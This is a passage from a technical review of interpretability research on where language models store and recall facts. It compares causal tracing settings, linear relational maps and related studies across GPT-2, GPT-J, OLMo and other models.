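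These directions affect recall. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the state of a familiar name, the attention heads that normally extract facts attended less to that name. Adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect. This could explain much of the knockout result even if cues play no part, because blocking attention to an unfamiliar name will have little effect on the model's answers if those heads already attend little to it. Ferrando and colleagues didn't trace guessable and unguessable facts separately, so their experiment makes this explanation plausible but doesn't test it on PRISM.

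The sets may also differ in their mix of relations. Saynova and colleagues give no counts by relation, but their procedure makes an even balance unlikely. They generated 2,000 invented people for each of the four relations about people, but only 700 towns for capital-of. Their name filter covers only place of birth, place of death and citizenship. It removes facts about people from the exact-recall set and adds predictions about invented people to the surface-cue set. If the early site matters less for citizenship than for capitals, some of the difference between exact recall and surface cues is due to the different relations in the two sets.

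There is evidence that the exact-recall set for capital-of includes answers the model guessed. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects in which the filters found no cue, and 938 of them were for capital-of. The model can't have learned facts about invented towns, so it must have relied on the name or the wording. Saynova and colleagues suspect that city names resemble the names of their countries in ways their filters can't detect, and they dropped these cases from the surface-cue set. But the names of real capitals can contain the same hidden cue, and a popular capital would still enter the exact-recall set, where only the page-view threshold gives some assurance that the model knows the fact. One example in that set is "Palermo is the capital of", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Sicily".

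The sets also differ in confidence, because Saynova and colleagues made their main maps from the highest-probability predictions in each set without matching the sets on probability. For GPT-2 XL, the top 1,000 predictions cover about three-quarters of the exact-recall prompts but only an eighth of the surface-cue prompts. When they used the lowest-probability predictions instead, the last token of the prompt became more important. Dividing by the total effect puts high- and low-probability predictions on one scale, but it can't correct for a difference in how the model arrives at them. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that either their test of confidence needs work or models behave in a qualitatively different way when the probability is low.

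The guesswork set is also an imperfect stand-in for CounterFact's lucky guesses because it includes wrong answers and answers that were only the model's second or third choice, like "Ohio" for the origin of Joseph Clay, who came from Philadelphia. Tracing studies use CounterFact facts that the model gets right, so the original experiments would have excluded the wrong guesses in the PRISM mixture and the 340 prompts about invented subjects.

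The average still isn't evidence about every fact, since the mixing argument requires only that some cases have a peak and others lack one. On the safest reading, PRISM shows that the early site is active when a model recognizes the subject and inactive when it doesn't. It remains unclear whether a cue suppresses the site for a familiar subject, and therefore whether real facts with a cue belong with the cases that lack a peak.

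Saynova and colleagues also note that PRISM is limited to English and to prompts that begin with the subject, and that names of bands or companies can carry cues the filters don't cover. The newest model they tested dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the four-way comparison on a later one. Guesses could well make up a smaller share of the sample for a current model that knows more of the facts. The exact-recall sets suggest this, since they contain three times as many facts for Llama 2 7B as for GPT-2 XL. But a current model is also likely to be good at guessing from names, as the nationality tests show, so a correct answer from it is no better proof of recall than one from an older model.

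### Separating the relation from the cue

The formula for mixtures also applies to a comparison between relations. Let the early site recover $E = 0.30$ of the lost probability for recalled facts and $C = 0.03$ for guesses, in every relation. If a model guesses 60% of native languages and 10% of capitals, the averages are 0.14 and 0.27. The map for capitals then has a peak twice as high, although the model recalls both kinds of fact in the same place. In general, for two relations $A$ and $B$,

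$$M_A - M_B = (g_B - g_A)(E - C),$$

so the gap depends entirely on how often the model guesses.

Template bias can also make a relation look faint on a map of raw probabilities. If the wording alone gives "English" a high probability, adding noise to the subject lowers that probability only slightly, which leaves little for any restored state to recover. Differences between relations also appear with other methods, and they need the same check for template bias whenever the facts come from CounterFact or LAMA.

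Filtering both relations would still leave some cues in place, and more in some relations than in others. A better test would use names that point to the wrong answer. If a model says that Daniel Ceccaldi's native language is French, his name can't explain its success. Researchers could compare people like him with people like Jean Marais, whose names point to the right answer, using the same relation and matching the two groups on popularity and on the probability of the answer. PRISM lacks this comparison between two groups of real, familiar people. If the early peak were equally high for both groups, guessable names would be much less of a worry.

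To compare relations, researchers could ask about the same people's birthplaces and fields of work. When the name opens the prompt, the undamaged state at its last token is identical for both questions, so neither the name's familiarity nor its spelling can account for a difference between the maps. To control for the template, they could use an answer set like WIKI-UNI's, in which every answer is equally common, so that the answer a template makes most likely would not be right too often. The dataset that Zhao and colleagues built from Poerner and colleagues' filtered questions has 100 templates for each of 41 relations, enough to test whether an answer stays the same when the wording changes. If two relations still had different maps with these controls and with answers matched on probability, the difference would be hard to attribute to guessing.

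## Whether the map depends on the measuring method

Meng and colleagues and Hase and colleagues both traced CounterFact facts in GPT-J, but with different settings. Meng and colleagues report a noise level of 0.025 and averaged raw probabilities for each token role. Hase and colleagues report a noise level of 0.094, though they say they followed Meng and colleagues. They also used windows half as wide and kept the largest fraction restored at any token. Any difference between the two maps could come from these choices.

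### Adding noise or swapping in another subject

Random noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training text. The main alternative is to swap in a real subject, using "The Colosseum is in" as the damaged version of "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL. They took 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data, each pair matched for token count, and restored five neighbouring MLP modules at the last subject token.

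The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swapping. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the swapping peak across window widths, and GPT-2 Large also had a more pronounced peak with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. Their evidence comes from the smallest GPT-2 on a different task, completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In clean runs, the attention heads that copy the name gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. With noise added to the second "John", they gave "Mary" 0.26 and "John" 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered all of the lost performance after a swap, but only about half after noise. This suggests that noise disrupts more than researchers intend. But noise made restoration less effective in that task, whereas it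 makes the factual peaks higher, so this disruption can't fully explain the higher peaks.

The two methods may remove different information. Noise hides that the Eiffel Tower is a tower, a landmark and a place in Europe, and restoring the early site may bring all of this back. Swapping in the Colosseum keeps much of this information, so restoration only supplies what distinguishes the two buildings. After a swap, the restored modules also have to outweigh the evidence for Rome at the other tokens. If so, part of the noise peak comes from general information about the subject, and recall could still happen at the early site even if the peak is low after swapping. Zhang and Nanda didn't test this explanation, and they don't claim that the noise results are illusory.

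No fixed correction can account for the difference between swapping tokens and adding noise, because its size varies with the task. When Zhang and Nanda traced arithmetic in GPT-J, swapping produced peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did for addition and subtraction, but about equally sharp peaks for multiplication.

The robustness checks in Meng and colleagues' appendix all use noise, so they can't show whether the map depends on using noise. The checks extend the noise to the next token, match it to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, or draw it from a uniform distribution. The effects were smaller each time, but the early site remained. The finding is therefore fairly robust to the type of noise, but less robust to replacing noise with a real subject.

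Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested different amounts of noise on a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each of its MLP blocks has 128 separate parts, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. Lu and colleagues restored the contribution of one expert in layer 44 at the last token of the prompt. Their score was the right answer's logit minus a false answer's logit.

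| Noise, in standard deviations | Lead lost to noise | Lead recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% |

The recovered lead rose almost fivefold, but its share of the loss (calculated here from Lu and colleagues' averages) stayed close to 8%. The amount of noise may therefore matter little once the effect is divided by the loss. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layer and the expert in advance, so their test can't show whether noise changes where the effect peaks. They also tested the end of the prompt rather than the early site.

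Even the meaning of "three standard deviations" varies between studies. Meng and colleagues measured the spread of token embeddings in a body of text, while Lu and colleagues used the model's whole embedding matrix. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses only subject tokens.

### Restoring one layer or a window of several

Meng and colleagues used windows because single MLP modules had almost no effect, but a window can create a peak that no single layer has. Suppose the probability of the right answer depends on a score $z$ (its log-odds):

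$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In this invented example, $z$ is −6 in the damaged run. Restoring layer 4, 5 or 6 raises $z$ by 2, and restoring any other layer does not change it. The table gives the rise in probability in percentage points.

| Centre layer | That layer alone | Window of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 49.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.6 |

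The three layers contribute equally, and each effect is small enough to miss. The window produces a sharp peak at layer 5, more than ten times the sum of their individual effects.

Zhang and Nanda found a milder version of this in GPT-2 XL. When they corrupted prompts with noise and measured probability, the peaks for windows of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects. The curve that relates $z$ to probability can't be the only reason, because windows typically exceeded the sums by at least 20% across their combinations of settings, some of which measured logit difference instead. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may also keep out damaged information, or that several layers may do together what none can do alone. They recommend trying single layers first and treating a window's result as the joint effect of all its layers.

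A flat single-layer map is also hard to interpret. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), restoring the state at one layer of LLaMA-2 13B had an average effect of about zero at every depth. The computation could be spread over many layers, or the test could have missed it. The paper lists restoring several consecutive layers among the experiments needed to distinguish these explanations.

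Windows can move peaks as well as magnify them. In a 28-layer model, a ten-layer window at layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, but a window at layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, which gives layer 5 an advantage over the four layers below it. When Hase and colleagues narrowed the window on GPT-J, one cluster of peaks moved from layer 5 towards layer 1 and another from layer 24 towards layer 28. This matters for GPT-J because its early site is so close to the bottom of the network. Zhang and Nanda also note that the first MLP module in GPT-2 models strongly affects the output whatever the task, so any window that includes it will show a large effect.

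### Scoring by probability or by logit difference

The same curve exaggerates the difference between a strong site and a weak one when effects are measured in probability. If $z$ starts at −4, a site that adds 2 raises the probability by 10 points, and a site that adds 4 raises it by 48. The second site looks almost five times as important, although its effect on the score is only twice as large.

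The measuring method affects the claim that recall happens at the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers of GPT-2 XL and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Damage | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject's name is corrupted with noise and effects are measured by logit difference, the middle of the name has a larger total effect than its end. In GPT-J, too, the last subject token stood out more when effects were measured by probability. These results are among the hardest to reconcile with the view that all facts are recalled at one site. But the totals include the lowest layers, where the first MLP module has its general effect, so they don't show that the middle tokens matter more in the middle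 layers.

A component that raises the logits of the right and wrong answers equally doesn't change the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage because such a component isn't specific to the fact. But it also means that a map based on logit difference leaves out some of what the additive account of recall describes.

Scoring by probability can hide components that work against the right answer. If the damage has already cut that answer's probability to 3%, no component can lower it by more than three percentage points. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known harmful heads in the task with John and Mary when they scored by probability after a swap.

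### Averaging effects or normalizing each fact first

Researchers who report the fraction restored can calculate it for each fact and then average, or divide the average effect by the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\mathrm{IE}_k}{\mathrm{TE}_k}
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\frac{\sum_k \mathrm{IE}_k}{\sum_k \mathrm{TE}_k}.$$

Hase and colleagues used the first formula. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a version of the second that replaces the loss with the gain from a reference intervention, though the paper isn't about factual recall.

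The first formula gives every fact equal weight, but it is unstable when noise removes very little probability. Suppose nine facts each lose 0.50 and recover 0.15, or 30%, while a tenth loses 0.01 and recovers 0.04, or 400%. The first formula gives 67% and the second gives 31%. In Saynova and colleagues' audit, noise made 22 CounterFact facts more likely. Their loss is negative, so a helpful restoration would count as harmful under the first formula. Requiring a minimum loss for each fact would avoid both problems.

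Normalizing first could also move a peak if confident and unconfident facts peaked in different places. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests this on newer models by dividing facts into thirds according to the clean probability of the right answer. From the least to the most confident third, the peak fraction restored was 73%, 65% and 86% in Llama-3-8B, and 72%, 69% and 77% in Qwen2.5-7B. For every third in both models, the peak stayed in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. In these models, confidence seems to affect the peak's height much more than its location.

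### Taking the last subject token or the largest effect at any token

Averaging the effects at one token position assumes that the position plays the same role in every fact. Taking the largest effect at any token avoids that assumption but inflates the result, especially for longer prompts, which give more values to choose from.

Measuring effects at one shared location or at the best location for each fact can change which module looks stronger. In Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL, attention had the larger effect at the best shared location (8.0 points, compared with about 6.5 for the MLP modules). The MLP modules had the larger effect when the best location was chosen separately for each fact (15.1 points, compared with 10.9 for attention). The location of the largest MLP effect varies more between facts, so averaging across facts reduces MLP effects more.

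Taking the largest effect at any token also mixes the early and late sites. Hase and colleagues used this method and found that the effect for many facts in GPT-J peaked in layers 16 to 20, well above the usual early site. Some of these peaks may therefore belong to the late site.

### Freezing a module or blocking its output

The severing test measures how much of a restored state's effect passes through the frozen module. A knockout that zeroes the module's output in an undamaged run measures how much the answer depends on that output as a whole.

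For example, blocking the first MLP module in GPT-2 would probably ruin the answer to almost any prompt. But freezing it can't reduce the effect of a state restored at layer 15 of the same token, because that state already contains what the module added. The two methods also replace the module's output with different values. The damaged output used in freezing still does some of the module's general work, such as keeping the state within its usual range, while the zero used in blocking does none of it.

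A module can therefore matter in a knockout but make little difference when frozen, as Choe and colleagues found for early attention in Qwen models. They suggest that information can take a route around a frozen attention module. Their two tests also used different scores. The severing test, which froze modules, used the right answer's probability, while the knockout used the share of the model's top 50 words that were related to the subject.

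Different methods sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing with MLP knockouts and a gradient-based estimate on two diffusion models. Across layers, both alternatives had rank correlations with tracing between 0.90 and 0.98. But all three curves used ten-layer windows, so neighbouring points shared nine of their ten layers, which makes broad agreement more likely. Meng and colleagues had found that another gradient method gave scattered maps for single facts in GPT-2 XL, with no sign of the early site.

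### What two studies must share

The main tracing settings differ across all five of these studies.

| Study | Damage | Layers restored together | Score | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | noise | 10 | probability | each token role |
| Hase and colleagues | noise | 5 | fraction restored, per fact | largest at any token |
| Zhang and Nanda | noise and swapping | 1, 3, 5 and 10 | probability and logit difference | last subject token, then all |
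| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | noise | 10 | fraction restored, per fact | each token role |
| Lu and colleagues | noise | 1 | logit difference | last token of the prompt |

To be comparable, two maps need to use the same method of damage, apply it to the same tokens and, for noise, define the standard deviation in the same way. Their windows also need to cover the same share of the network and treat its edges alike. The prompts need the same wording too, because in *KnowledgeDebugger* the peak moved again, to layer 12, with a third prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location.

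The score, the order of averaging and the choice of token also have to match. If the score is a logit difference, the wrong answer used to calculate it must match too. Researchers who have kept the logits for every fact, token and layer can change these choices and recalculate the results, but changing the type of damage or the window requires a new experiment.

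## Whether the map changes from one relation to another

Suppose researchers trace 100 facts, and two groups of facts behave differently at the last subject token. For 70 facts, restoring the MLP modules raises the probability of the right answer by 0.10 and restoring attention raises it by 0.01. For the other 30, the MLP effect is only 0.01 and the attention effect is 0.06. The averages over all 100 are

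$$\text{MLP: } 0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.073, \qquad \text{attention: } 0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.06 = 0.025.$$

For 30 of the facts, attention is six times as important as the MLP modules. This is not visible on the averaged map, where MLP modules look about three times as important as attention.

Making a separate map for each relation might reveal a pattern that the overall average hides. If all 30 exceptions were about people's native languages, the map for that relation would show it. But each map would look like the overall average if every relation had a few exceptions. Meng and colleagues' averages are compatible with either case, or with no exceptions at all.

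Tracing and knockouts measure causal location, but most of the evidence on differences between relations is about other properties. Some of it is about decodability, or how easily an outside observer can read the answer or the relation from the model's internal states. Some is about learning speed, or how early in training the model gets a relation's facts right. A relation could be hard to decode and slow to learn but still depend on the same modules as the others.

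### Causal maps of single relations

Few causal-tracing maps of single relations seem to have been published. Niu and colleagues produced an averaged map for place of birth, but the effects were too small to be informative. Wei and colleagues damaged the relation's words instead of the subject, but they also reported an average.

The nearest substitute is in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, which covers three sets of questions, one of them about the cities in a country. Its causal-tracing maps for individual datasets are in an accompanying online folder. For each dataset, the paper itself reports a different measurement, which is how far the outputs of attention and MLP modules favour the right answers. In the middle layers, attention clearly promotes the right answers for cities, but much less clearly in the other two datasets. Attention's contribution therefore seems to vary with the question,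 although this measurement can't show whether the right answers depend on it.

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) ran a causal test on four models with 28 to 36 layers, copying the state at the last token of one prompt into another prompt, one layer at a time, and checking whether the model switched to the first prompt's answer. The relation took effect 10 to 16 tested layers before the subject did. A separate test at the subject's position showed that information about the subject was available there early on. The relations include capitals, past tenses and opposites, so quite different relations may share this order. But Agarwal reports that the order holds in all 16 combinations of model and threshold, not how often it holds across relations, and the main test covers the last token rather than the early site at the subject's position.

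Other causal work has a similar gap. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for single neurons that respond to particular subjects, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, and describes its causal tests as "still narrow in relation coverage". The detailed comparisons between relations come from studies of decodability.

### A linear map from the subject to the answer

Hernandez and colleagues studied how complicated the route from the subject to the answer is. Let $s$ be the state at the last subject token after a chosen layer, and let $F_r(s)$ be the final state from which the model reads its answer when the prompt asks about relation $r$. The function $F_r$ stands for everything the model does in between, including any later MLP modules at the subject. They tested whether a linear map could replace it:

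$$F_r(s) \approx \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

Each entry in the matrix $W_r$ is a slope that tells how much one number in the final state changes when one number in $s$ changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged these slopes over eight example subjects. The averaged slopes are too shallow, so they multiplied them by a factor $\beta$, which they set at 2.25 for GPT-J. The vector $b_r$ is the same for every subject. If the map works for instruments, the same $W_r$ and $b_r$ turn Miles Davis's state into "trumpet" and Cat Stevens's into "guitar".

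Their main score, faithfulness, measures decodability. For each of $N$ new subjects, they compared the model's top word $o_k$ with the linear map's top word $\hat{o}_k$ and calculated the share that matched:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{o}_k = o_k\big].$$

They also ran a causal test. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they inverted the map to find the change in his state that should produce that answer:

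$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}\,(z_{\text{guitar}} - z_{\text{trumpet}}),$$

where each $z$ is the final state for a musician who plays that instrument. (In practice they used an approximate inverse, because an exact one magnifies small errors.) They then added $\Delta s$ to the state and checked whether the model's answer changed. Success shows that the model uses this information at the subject, but not which module put it there.

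In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for 22 of the 46 relations with published scores. These were 7 of the 26 factual relations, 5 of the 8 common-sense ones, 4 of the 6 linguistic ones and all 6 stereotyped associations, so the linear map fit factual relations least often. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo-3-7B in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, using the 28 relations whose subjects are named people, places or things.

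| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Best layer, GPT-J | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Successful edits, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 3 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Country's largest city | 24 | 10 | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 6 | 65% | 87% | 92% |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 9 | 59% | 76% | 89% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 6 | 36% | 68% | 80% |
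| Product's maker | 30 | 4 | 31% | 54% | 68% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 6 | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person's father | 968 | 8 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6 | 6% | 31% | 5% |
| Verb's past tense | 76 | 11 | 95% | 97% | not tested |

The figures for OLMo-3-7B are somewhat inflated, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ using the same subjects that they scored. But differences between relations also appear in other models. When Hernandez and colleagues ranked the relations by faithfulness, the ranking in GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2 XL and at 0.71 with the ranking in LLaMA-13B.

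None of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% for chief executives at any layer. They suggest that when the answers are names of people or companies, there may be too many for a model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it may use a more complicated process across several layers.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel. Niu and colleagues' list of ParaRel's relations includes neither parents nor chief executives, and only two relations on it are one-to-one, both about capitals. The averaged traces behind the original map therefore almost certainly leave out the relations that fit the linear map worst.

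A poor linear fit still doesn't prove that the model recalls a fact outside the early site. MLP modules at that site could retrieve a chief executive's name in a form that later layers decode nonlinearly. A good fit doesn't confirm the early site either, because the linear map also approximates the later MLP modules, which could be retrieving the fact themselves.

### Why the best layer is a poor guide to location

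In GPT-J, the best layer for the linear map ranges from the embedding, before any layer has run, to layer 11 of 28, depending on the relation. For 35 of the 46 relations it falls between layers 3 and 8, the same range that Meng and colleagues had identified by tracing. This overlap doesn't necessarily confirm the early site, or mean that the other 11 relations are exceptions with a site of their own.

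The two relations about cities show why that would be a mistake. The best layer is 3 for a country's capital and 10 for its largest city, even though the subjects of both relations are countries. Of the 18 countries on both lists, half have the same city as the answer to both. Edits succeeded 99% of the time at each relation's best layer. Probably several layers work almost equally well, and small differences determine which is best.

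The rule for choosing a layer also matters. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer where edits worked best, which favours low layers because later tokens may already have received information about the original subject before an edit at a high layer. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer with the highest faithfulness. Of the six layers they tried, layer 17, about halfway up OLMo-3-7B, was best for 15 of the 28 relations.

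The layer at which the map stops working can also depend on the wording. For the sport an athlete plays, the map worked in GPT-J from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. It did not fail this way when the sport followed the athlete's name directly, without "plays the sport of" in between. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the upper layers at the athlete's name switch to predicting the next word. In the normal prompt that word is "plays", so the state no longer has to represent the sport.

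### Predicting the fit without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues wanted to know whether they could predict a relation's faithfulness without using the relation at all. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "Russia is known for", and calculated which words the subject's state favours more than the states of similar subjects do:

$$L(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s_e - s_i).$$

Here $s_e$ is the state for Russia, the $s_i$ are states for other countries, and $J_i$ contains the slopes at country $i$. The subtraction is meant to favour words such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe", which would also suit Spain or Italy. Rohweder and colleagues call this the entity lens. They then checked how high the lens ranked the model's answer to the real question.

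In all seven models, relations whose answers ranked higher tended to have more faithful linear maps. The last column gives the result for the logit lens, a simpler method that reads the subject's state directly as vocabulary.

| Model | Correlation, entity lens | Correlation, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
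| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that decodability depends largely on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's state, and less on the relation. This is plausible, but the exact correlations are sensitive to small details of the setup. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was 0.34 with the original neutral prompt and 0.66 when a line break was added before it. In OLMo-3-7B, two relations about years at first scored 100% because both the model and the linear map were predicting the space before the year. Leaving that error in would have lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

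The lens also works much less well for individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between a fact's rank under the lens and its rank under the linear map was 0.24. This is partly because a subject can be mistaken for another with a similar name. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens favoured the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for it.

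In a more direct test of whether relations share a mechanism, Rohweder and colleagues swapped $\beta W_r s$, the only term in $\beta W_r s + b_r$ that depends on the subject, between relations. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the linear map for capitals named 12 capitals correctly with its own subject term, 12 with the term from the largest-city map, and none without a subject term. The result was similar for 24 athletes, using the maps for an athlete's sport and playing position. Each map gave 21 right answers with the other's subject term.

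These pairs of relations therefore seem to use mostly the same information about the subject, while the constant determines which type of answer comes out. That fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that MLP modules at the last token favour a whole class of answers whatever the subject. But the relations in each pair are closely related. With a subject term from a prompt about currency, the map for capitals produced only 6 of the 22 correct answers. The linear maps also only approximate the model, which produced all 22.

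### Recognizing the relation from attention heads

Popovič and Färber also measured decodability, but of the relation rather than the answer. They tested classifiers on attention-head outputs, using 16 relations instead of five to make the test harder. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 40% to 99%.

| Relation | Different answers in Wikidata | F1 score |
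|---|---|---|
| Star's constellation | 88 | 99% |
| Singer's voice type | 96 | 91% |
| What a bridge crosses | 15,572 | 90% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 47% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 41% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 40% |

Relations with fewer possible answers were much easier to recognize. Across all 16 relations, the rank correlation between the number of answers and the F1 score is about −0.86. But the relations also differ in other ways. Wikidata typically links a mother and child in both directions, so a classifier could easily confuse the two relations. The sentences for the easier relations also tend to share more of their wording. Popovič and Färber say that their analysis can't separate the possible causes.

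They also counted the attention heads needed to account for 95% of the evidence behind a classifier's decisions. The classifiers were more precise for relations that needed only a few heads. Popovič and Färber say that the number of possible answers predicts how concentrated a relation is in particular heads, but their published correlations link each of these two quantities to precision, not to each other. They also caution that the concentration is a property of the trained classifier and not of the language model. A classifier may find enough evidence in five heads even if the model uses fifty. So their results are good evidence that relations with few answers are easier to recognize, but not that the model handles them in fewer places.

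### Locations and names during training

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly a model learns different relations. It tested OLMo-7B, a 2024 model, at 40 points during training, 5,000 steps apart, and again at the end. The location group covered 113 facts across seven relations, and the name group covered 47 facts across three (who wrote a book, who directed a film and who is a company's chief executive). The location group also includes the sport a person plays and a country's official language, so it is really a group of relations whose answers are not personal names.

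OLMo-7B first answered 80% of the location questions correctly after about 25,000 training steps, but took about 70,000 to do so for names. From roughly 65,000 steps, the right name was usually among the model's ten most likely answers, so the model mostly still had to learn to rank it above the others. Hakimi and colleagues think the likely reason is that the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so a name has more competing answers.

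Hakimi and colleagues also looked for differences inside the model. Their method works backwards from the predicted word, keeping only connections whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. This gives weaker evidence about which components contribute than a knockout does, because it changes nothing in the model. The differences in attention heads between the two groups were so small that they combined the groups for most of their analysis. But in layers 10 to 18, name relations used more heads, and those heads changed roles more often during training. All 32 MLP modules contributed to the answers, but the method treats each module as one unit, so it can't compare neurons.

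The large gap in learning speed thus came with only small differences in the components involved. If separate components recalled locations and names, the difference should be larger, at least among attention heads.

### Which explanation fits the differences best

The number of possible answers matters mostly at the extremes. With only a few answers, a linear map can produce the right one even if it isn't prominent in the subject's state. The map for a landmark's continent was 92% faithful in OLMo-3-7B, well above what the entity lens predicted. With hundreds of answers, each belonging to one or two subjects, the map fails almost completely. Between these extremes, the number of answers predicts faithfulness poorly. The relations for native language and product maker each have 30 different answers in the dataset, but faithfulness in GPT-J was 65% for native language and 31% for product maker.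 Across the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the average number of subjects per answer correlated only weakly (0.36) with faithfulness.

How often a fact appears in training seems a more promising explanation. Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in OLMo's training text and found that faithfulness had a correlation of 0.57 with the number mentioning the answer, 0.46 with the number mentioning both subject and answer, and only 0.14 with the number mentioning the subject. They also cite 2025 work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found more faithful linear maps where subjects and answers often occur together. These comparisons are exploratory, and other differences between the relations could explain the results.

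A comparison within one relation is more persuasive. Of the 22 countries in the swapping experiment, 9 came from the original dataset and 13 were added that appear less often in text. The linear map gave the correct capital for 7 of the 9 but only 5 of the 13. Some of its errors were cities strongly associated with the country, such as Paris for Ivory Coast and Geneva for Switzerland. The relation is the same for all these countries, so neither the type of answer nor the wording can explain the gap. But the sample is small, and frequency may not be the only difference between the two groups.

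The type of answer is hard to separate from the number of answers, because most sets of personal names are large. Superheroes' real names are an exception, with 100 answers in the dataset. The linear map was 44% faithful for them in GPT-J, compared with 21% for the locations of company headquarters, so personal names are not always harder than places. The scores for names are also inexact, because both studies compare only the first token. The names of the 962 mothers in the dataset start with only 380 different tokens in GPT-J, and OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they had studied.

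Guessing could account for some of the high scores, and neither study of linear maps applied the controls for surface cues. The clearest case is native language. In a sample of 100 people from the dataset, 69 were French speakers, and OLMo-3-7B answered "French" for 65 of them. A map that always gave "French" would therefore have matched the model at least 65% of the time in that sample. Hernandez and colleagues report the same figure, 65%, for the faithfulness of their map for this relation in GPT-J. The sample may not be typical of the dataset, and the models differ, but a score of 65% for native language is still much weaker evidence of linear recall than a similar score would be for a relation with evenly spread answers.

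## Whether the map holds for other kinds of fact

The relations compared so far mostly link named people, places and companies to other names. Researchers have also traced common-sense judgements, facts that change with time, facts in other languages and facts about things in pictures. In nearly every case, they changed the prompt as well as the kind of knowledge. A fact about a particular year needs a date in the prompt, and a question about a picture adds several hundred tokens. Any difference in where the model recalls this knowledge may therefore be due to the prompt.

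### Common sense

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, traced judgements about the plausibility of short statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" (true) and "Furnishings make noise" (false). They gave the model each statement in full and had it output "True" or "False". They didn't ask it for a missing object because common-sense statements often have many right ones. For example, people eat rice, meat and bread.

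Without special training, GPT-2 XL classified 51.3% of the statements in one dataset and 51.9% in another correctly, which is close to chance, and its traces showed no pattern. After Gupta and colleagues trained it on similar statements, its accuracy rose to 77% and 74%, and its traces showed clear peaks. They added noise to the subject, the verb and the object in separate runs. Apart from the usual late effects at the end of the prompt, the strongest effects were at the last token of whichever part they had added noise to.

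| Damaged part | Peak layer, GPT-2 Large (of 36) | Peak layer, GPT-2 XL (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | 5 |
| Verb | 4 | 5 |
| Object | 12 | 12 |

Freezing the MLP modules removed much of the effect of states in the early layers, as it had for encyclopedic facts. So the finding replicates for module type and, when the subject is damaged, for token position, but not for layer. The subject peak in GPT-2 XL is at layer 5, whereas Meng and colleagues found it at layer 15.

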